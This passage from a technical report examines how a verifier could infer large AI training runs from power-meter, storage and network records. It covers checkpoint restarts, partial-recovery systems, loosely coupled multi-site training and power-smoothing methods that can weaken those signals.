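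After a typical training fault, power drops, the machines read a large checkpoint, and power returns to its earlier level. The full sequence is more specific to training than any one of its parts. Grid faults and demand response also cause power to drop, but the machines don't then reload a checkpoint. Starting a new server group can cause a similar read, but power doesn't drop first.

A rough calculation shows how much it could help to see a power drop, a large read and a return to the earlier power level in that order. Suppose a serving site makes large reads at random times, averaging one an hour. The chance that one begins within 15 minutes of an unrelated drop is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. If power also returns to within a few percent of its earlier level half the time, the full sequence follows 11% of drops. For training, assume it follows only 80% of drops, because some runs recover from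 copies in other machines' memory instead of making a large read. Seeing the full sequence then multiplies the odds of training by 0.80 ÷ 0.11, or about 7, on top of any change due to the drop alone.

This advantage mostly disappears if the serving site's drops come from crashes, because a crashed cluster also has to reload its model and returns to about the same level if demand hasn't changed. It may read even more than usual because its in-memory caches are empty. If half of the site's drops are crashes, the sequence follows about 56% of them, and the factor falls from 7 to 1.4.

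Before a training fault, the verifier should see regular writes of about the same size as the later read, unless the reload involves several copies. Afterward, power should return across the whole job at once, whereas serving groups can return one by one as they finish loading.

The timing of the next save can also help distinguish a restart from a stall or a scheduled backup. Suppose a run saves at 12:00 and then after every 30 minutes of training. It fails at 12:20 and resumes at 12:30 from the 12:00 checkpoint. It must repeat 20 minutes of work, so its next save comes at 13:00, a full interval after it resumed. If the job had only stalled for those ten minutes without reloading, the save would come at 12:40. A backup scheduled every half hour would run at 12:30 in either case.

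A backup would look like a restart only if the site recovered just after a backup had begun. If recovery times are random, the next backup would come 28 to 30 minutes later only one time in 15, and three such matches in a row would happen about once in 3,400 tries. The test fails if the run recovers from a newer local copy, because the next shared save then comes sooner. Nobody appears to have tried the test on real records.

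A simulation restarting after a crash would pass all of these tests, because it also reloads its latest saved state and repeats lost work. The order of events can help distinguish training from serving and ordinary operations, but a verifier who suspects a simulation still has to examine the job itself.

| Cause | Mark it imitates | Observation that would separate it from a large training run |
|---|---|---|
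| Scientific simulation | Regular saves, synchronized drops, restarts | Short jobs, uneven write sizes, or the contents of a saved file |
| Loss of user traffic | Sudden drop across a site | User traffic falls at the same time, with little to reload |
| Software update | Dips and large reads | Servers change in small groups and read the same old weights |
| Saved attention caches | Large reads from storage | Reads far exceed writes, and the writes are small and steady |
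| Batch inference | Many GPUs start or stop together | Very little data written |
| Backup | Regular, large bursts | Fixed times of day, with no pause in computing |
| Maintenance | Long drop in power | A log entry that a visit can confirm |
| Cooling fault | Drop across a hall | Coolant warms up before power falls |
| Demand response | Drop that lasts minutes or hours | A matching request in the utility's records |
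| Grid fault | Short stall or long restart | A voltage dip just before, and drops at other sites |
| Crashed serving cluster | Drop, read and return in the same order | No regular saves beforehand, and groups return one by one |
| Permitted fine-tuning | Full-sized checkpoints | Short run, and new jobs load only the weights |
| Permitted reinforcement learning | Full-sized checkpoints, drops and restarts | Serving-like reads between updates, and the declared split between generation and updates |

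## Judging a trace in which the marks are weak or missing

A training run can also escape notice because it leaves few of the expected marks. Idle processors waste money and sudden drops in load can damage equipment, so engineers have worked to reduce both. Some methods keep most of a run going after a fault, and others keep the power draw steady while the processors wait.

### Restarting only part of a run

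Recovery used to take so long that it was almost certain to show on a power meter. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts it at tens of minutes on a large cluster, partly because setting up communication among just 2,048 GPUs can take over 1,000 seconds. Spare machines and copies of the training state in memory have shortened this. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a recovery that used both on 64 A100 GPUs and took 88 seconds, 53 of which the GPUs spent repeating lost work. Power should therefore stay low for only about 35 seconds, plus the time it takes to detect the fault.

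Leto shortens recovery further. On each machine, a separate program holds the model's state while a standby copy of the training process waits. If the main process crashes but the hardware still works, the standby takes over without reloading a checkpoint or repeating finished steps. In tests on up to 72 GPUs, recovery was 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than with the best checkpoint-based methods. When the hardware has failed, Leto falls back on ordinary checkpoints. In 19 large ByteDance jobs, restarting on the same hardware fixed only 22.7% of failures.

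Amazon sells a service that replaces a faulty machine and copies the training state from healthy ones, as AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports checkpointless training* (2025) explains. Viswanathan, in *Checkpointless training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, reports that recovery used to take 15 to 30 minutes or more and now takes under two. AWS used the method to train its latest Nova models on tens of thousands of processors. Although the method is called checkpointless, Viswanathan says only that it reduces the need for traditional checkpoints, so a verifier shouldn't assume that a run using it never saves.

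Salpekar and colleagues ran one test of Meta's system for continuing a run without the part that failed. They used 98,000 H100s, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs. Each replica holds a full copy of the model and sits inside one data center building. When a GPU fails, the others wait up to 60 seconds, drop its replica and repeat the interrupted step. The remaining 11 replicas then continue training while the dropped one restarts, copies the current state from the memory of healthy GPUs and rejoins.

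Meta reports a total stall of three minutes per failure, down from ten, which would raise the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. The stalls in the test were longer, with the first lasting about three minutes and rejoining adding roughly 100 seconds. A software bug and Meta's own power smoother together caused half of the first stall. The three-minute total seems to assume fixes for both, which Meta had not yet retested at that scale. With the measured stalls, the share would be about 72%.

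A power meter would show two short drops with a shallow dip between them instead of one long drop. At 667 W per GPU, the load would fall by about 66 MW for a minute and a half, return to within 5.5 MW of its earlier level, and fall again when the replica rejoined. The two full stalls would last three minutes in total and change a 15-minute average by about 14%, compared with 40% for a ten-minute outage of the whole run. But the failed replica would still take ten minutes to rebuild, so a meter on that replica's racks would show the full outage. A verifier with readings from each hall or switchboard therefore loses much less information than one with only the main meter.

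The storage record also no longer shows a large read after a fault, and the timing of the next save no longer reveals a restart, because the run continues from where it was. But one replica still writes a full checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step, in case the whole system has to reboot. For a model with two trillion parameters, each save would be about 28 TB.

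Salpekar and colleagues describe other designs. Oobleck and ReCycle rearrange the work among the surviving GPUs, while Bamboo duplicates some computation, which slows the run even when nothing fails. *SPARe* combines redundancy with checkpoints. *All is Not Lost* (2025) recovers a lost section of the model in about 30 seconds without any saved copy, but needs more training steps than duplicating the computation would. In reinforcement learning, only some of the load may drop after a fault because, according to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), the machines that generate text can keep working while the part that updates the model recovers.

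### Training across loosely coupled sites

Google's training run for Gemini 2.5 could continue on fewer processors after a local failure, but the whole run had to pause while it reorganized. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) try to remove that pause in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They split the run into "learners," which are smaller synchronous jobs, each with its own copy of the model. At every step, a learner sends one of 24 fragments of its model to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived and sends back the result. No learner waits for another, and a learner that fails catches up later.

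Most of the evidence on failures comes from simulation in which each chip fails once a year on average, nearly six times as often as in Llama 3's record.

| Simulated chips | Average time between failures | Useful work, one job that can shrink | Useful work, eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 58% | 88% |

Douillard and colleagues also report 100% uptime for eight learners at both sizes. Uptime here means that training is advancing somewhere in the system. The load can still vary, because when one of eight equal learners stops, an eighth of the processors stop with it. The learners also step at their own pace, so their power swings partly cancel. If the timing is random, the combined swing is typically about 35% of that of a single synchronous run. In real training of models with up to 9 billion parameters, quality was about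 the same as with ordinary methods.

Learners can be far apart because they need only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Suppose an operator divides 98,304 GPUs equally among 12 sites. At Llama 3's failure rate, a single synchronous run across all of them would stop about 47 times a day. With a separate learner at each site, each site would stop about four times a day, and its meter would show each stop at full depth. A verifier at one site could still recognize training but would underestimate the run's size by a factor of 12. To apply a compute limit, the verifier would have to find out which sites are training the same model, for example from traffic between them or from checkpoints of equal size.

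Training across several sites can also be tightly coupled. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 sites that exchange gradients at every step, about once every five seconds. A fault at one site would soon stall all the others. Simultaneous drops in power demand on separate grids would therefore be strong evidence of a shared training run, although nobody seems to have looked for them. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to spread runs out mainly when they can't get enough power in one place.

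### How power smoothing works

Power smoothing keeps a facility's draw steady when its computing load changes suddenly. The simplest method is to give idle GPUs unneeded arithmetic. Firefly, a program that Choukse and colleagues built, checks each GPU's activity every millisecond and starts multiplying matrices when activity falls. It can raise the power to the GPU's limit and slows training by less than 5%, but it wastes energy and ties up processor cores on the host. It also shares each GPU with the training job in a way that lets a crash in one bring down the other, so it should hide a save or a short stall more reliably than a restart.

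Nvidia's GB200 has a similar function in hardware. The operator sets a minimum power level, limits on how fast power may rise or fall, and a "stop delay." The stop delay is how long an idle GPU stays at the minimum before its power ramps down. The highest allowed minimum is 90% of the GPU's rated power. At that setting, a stall would lower GPU power by 10% instead of the 86% calculated for an H100. If GPUs use 70% of a rack's power, the rack's load would fall by 7% instead of 60%. When Choukse and colleagues simulated the 90% minimum on a real training trace, energy use rose by 10.5%. Whether the minimum hides a two-minute save depends on the stop delay.

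Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes capacitors in the newer GB300's power supplies that store 65 joules per GPU. A 600 W drop per GPU would fill them in about a tenth of a second. During longer gaps, the GPU burns power while it waits for work, then tapers off if none arrives. Nvidia measured a 30% lower peak in grid demand when it trained a language model with the new power supplies. It also plans to offer them for the GB200.

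A rack battery absorbs the unused power instead of burning it. In *EasyRider*, the battery takes up the whole drop at first, then gradually lets the grid's supply fall to the new level. If the load drops suddenly, the share of the drop that has reached the grid after *t* seconds is

1 − e^(−*βt*),

where *β* sets the speed. With the prototype's value of 0.1 per second, this gives:

| Time since the drop | Share visible on the grid side |
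|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5% |
| 10 s | 63% |
| 30 s | 95% |
| 2 min | Nearly 100% |

The battery therefore removes most of the regular power swings from training steps, but it only makes the power change more gradually at the start and end of a long pause. Jensen and colleagues show the same effect for the fault on their 40 MW cluster, where filtering limited the change to 2 MW per second. At that rate, even a fall from full load to zero would take only 20 seconds, so a ten-minute restart would still be obvious.

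How long the battery can hide a drop in power depends mostly on its settings. An 8 kW drop in the 10 kW prototype sends about 22 watt-hours into the battery before the grid draw adjusts. Hiding the drop for ten minutes would take 1.3 kWh, and the battery holds roughly 7 kWh. However, the prototype's battery is deliberately oversized, and a cheaper production version might not have enough capacity.

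Ma and colleagues propose running inference tasks while training pauses to save a checkpoint. Their scheduler predicts the next save, starts tasks up to five seconds before it and stops some of them when training resumes. In simulations, this cut the average disturbance to the grid's frequency by 68.5% to 89.6%. The scheduler lost 3.5% to 4.8% of requests by stopping tasks early. Larger batches also slowed some responses, and average completion times more than doubled on two of the four test sets.

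The method would be hard to extend to very large runs. The simulation had 16,304 GPUs available for inference, which was already too few for a 3 MW drop. At the same ratio, a 60 MW drop would need about 326,000. The method also depends on knowing when the pause will start, which is possible for a scheduled checkpoint but not for a fault.

### What it takes to hide a ten-minute outage

The energy that smoothing must absorb or burn is the size of the drop multiplied by its length. A drop of 60 MW is roughly what 90,000 H100s would produce if they all stopped:

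| Length of the drop | Energy for 60 MW |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 kWh |
| 2 minutes | 2 MWh |
| 10 minutes | 10 MWh |

The capacitors in 90,000 GB300s would hold about 1.6 kWh, far too little even for one second. Backup batteries are closer to the right size. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) says these batteries can typically run a data center for five minutes, which takes 8.3 MWh at a 100 MW site. But a backup battery must stay well charged for emergencies, so it would have little room to absorb a sudden surplus. Hiding long outages would take a large site battery with spare capacity.

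That battery also has to discharge before the next outage. If a run stopped for ten minutes out of every 18, as Meta estimated for ordinary recovery at 100,000 GPUs, the battery would have only the eight minutes of full load to do so. It could hold the site's draw flat at the average level, about 33 MW below full load, but would need 4.4 MWh of usable capacity.

Burning the power avoids the storage problem. At 10 cents per kWh, filling one ten-minute gap costs about $1,000, so filling 80 such gaps a day would cost about $80,000. That is a lot to waste but probably affordable for a company running 90,000 GPUs. A more serious difficulty is that the filler has to keep running on machines whose job has just crashed and may be restarting.

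Choukse and colleagues doubt that enough energy storage to cover the ramps at the start and end of a job is worth buying, because these ramps are rare. Utilities don't require it either. They limit how fast a load may change and how strongly it may oscillate, and a long outage can meet both limits if power falls and recovers gradually. Smoothing installed to meet these limits is therefore likely to remove the iteration cadence first and leave many restarts visible.

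| Method | One-second swing | Two-minute save | Ten-minute outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler computation | Hides it | Hides it | Only if the filler survives the fault |
| GB200 power minimum | Hides most of it | If the stop delay is long enough | If the stop delay is long enough and the GPU stays on |
| GB300 capacitors alone | Reduce it | No | No |
| Rack battery, as tested | Hides most of it | Softens the edges | Softens the edges |
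| Large site battery | Hides it if fast enough | Hides it | Needs 10 MWh of room for a 60 MW drop |
| Inference in checkpoint gaps | No | Hides most of it, if predicted | No |
| Dropping a failed replica | No | No | Leaves short stalls and a shallow dip |
| Loosely coupled learners | Reduce the combined swing | Depends on how they save | Confine it to one learner |

### How common these methods were by late 2026

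Kim and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that most training systems still relied on checkpoints to recover. AMD's guide for its GPU users, *Fault tolerance and elastic training*, calls checkpointing the foundation of all recovery and treats more advanced methods as additions to it. One addition is torchft, a PyTorch tool that lets the healthy part of a job continue, which Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report using on about a hundred GPUs in *Resilient Large-Scale Training*. There was also little basis for choosing between methods. *FailBench* (2026), which tests eight of them on seven kinds of distributed training, found no earlier study that compared them on the same cluster across such a range.

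The largest developers, which are also the most likely to cross a compute threshold, were ahead of most others. Google and Amazon had used some form of partial recovery for major models, and Meta had tested its own on nearly 100,000 GPUs. A verifier who learned what a restart looks like from the Llama 3 record could therefore miss restarts in newer runs.

The use of power smoothing was uneven. xAI installed Tesla's large batteries at its Colossus site in Memphis, and developers added a switch to PyTorch that fills gaps with dummy work. But *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) drew on interviews with more than three dozen power experts, several of whom said new sites weren't using enough smoothing equipment. Some batteries had worn out within months or weeks, although *EasyRider* projects a life of ten years or more for its own. In July 2026, Uptime Intelligence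 still described large power swings as a widely documented feature of training. Nobody seems to have published the share of sites that smooth their load, or the settings they use.

### What missing marks mean

Smoothing equipment is poor evidence that an operator is hiding something. Malik's sources describe cracked turbines and broken engines at data centers with volatile loads, so operators have good reason to smooth them. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) notes that NERC lists filler software, GPU smoothing and rack batteries as remedies for training sites. An honest operator who follows that advice will have a flatter power record.

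Smoothing equipment may still be weak evidence that a site trains models. Uptime Intelligence notes that inference doesn't create electrical patterns like those of training, so a site that only serves models has less reason to buy the equipment. If, to use invented figures, 60% of training sites and 30% of serving sites had smoothing, finding it would double the odds of training. The real ratio may be closer to one, because GPUs with built-in smoothing go to both kinds of site.

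A missing mark tells the verifier less as smoothing and partial recovery spread. A day without any site-wide drop counts strongly against a run on 16,384 GPUs only if its restarts are likely to be visible. The table extends the earlier calculation to larger chances that engineering hides all of them:

| Chance that a training site would hide every restart | Odds of training multiplied by | Probability of training, starting from 10% |
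|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.52 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.93 | 9% |

In the last case, the verifier has learned almost nothing. The chance in the first column varies by site, so a verifier should establish what the site's equipment can hide before treating weak or missing marks as reassuring.

Marks that do appear keep most of their value as evidence. A site that smooths its power draw but still shows eight long drops a day looks as much like a training site as an unsmoothed one with the same drops. The verifier should be more careful with shallow dips, since a 7% fall could come from a stalled run with a high power minimum or from a small change in ordinary work.

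### Measuring behind the smoothing

If a battery is flattening the record, the verifier can put a meter between the battery and the processors. If the batteries are in the racks, the meters must be too, but metering a sample of racks would be enough, because all the racks in a synchronous run stall together. If the run occupies a fifth of the racks, the chance that a random sample of 20 includes none of them is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. This works only if the operator cannot move work away from the metered racks, and some operators may refuse this much access.

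The battery's own power flow is an alternative. Ignoring losses,

processor load = grid draw + battery discharge − battery charge.

If the grid meter shows a constant 100 MW while the battery charges at 60 MW for ten minutes, the remaining load must have fallen to 40 MW. For a site battery, this calculation needs only two meters. *EasyRider* reads its battery's state of charge every five seconds, so similar records may already exist for rack batteries. However, the operator controls those records and could alter them.

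The cooling load is a rough check on those records. Energy that goes into a battery doesn't warm the processors, so the cooling system should have less heat to remove during a hidden outage. But the cooling system would respond too slowly to reveal a short stall.

None of these measurements helps much against filler computation or a GPU's power minimum, because the processors are still drawing the power and producing the heat. Measuring traffic on the training network would probably help more, since machines stop exchanging gradients during a restart even if filler keeps every GPU busy. Several minutes of full power with almost no traffic between machines would be unusual at a busy serving site. Measuring that traffic requires access to the network switches, and nobody appears to have tested the method.

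Storage records are useful because power smoothing doesn't affect them. A blocking save that a battery hides from the grid still writes the same number of bytes. Partial recovery removes many of the reads, but Meta's design keeps the regular writes. The absence of regular writes is less informative than their presence, because saves can stay local or arrive slowly.

An operator who wants to conceal a run can use the same equipment as everyone else, set to cover longer pauses. The verifier still has an advantage because the operator would have to hide the signs of training in the power, storage and network records all at once, though how hard that would be is unknown.

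The verifier can also test a site by having the operator, with the utility's agreement, stop a known block of GPUs for ten minutes while the verifier watches the meter. If the drop appears at the expected size, the current settings don't hide outages of that length, and a record without drops becomes informative again. But the operator could change the settings the next day, so the verifier would need to repeat the test at short notice or keep a continuous record of the settings.
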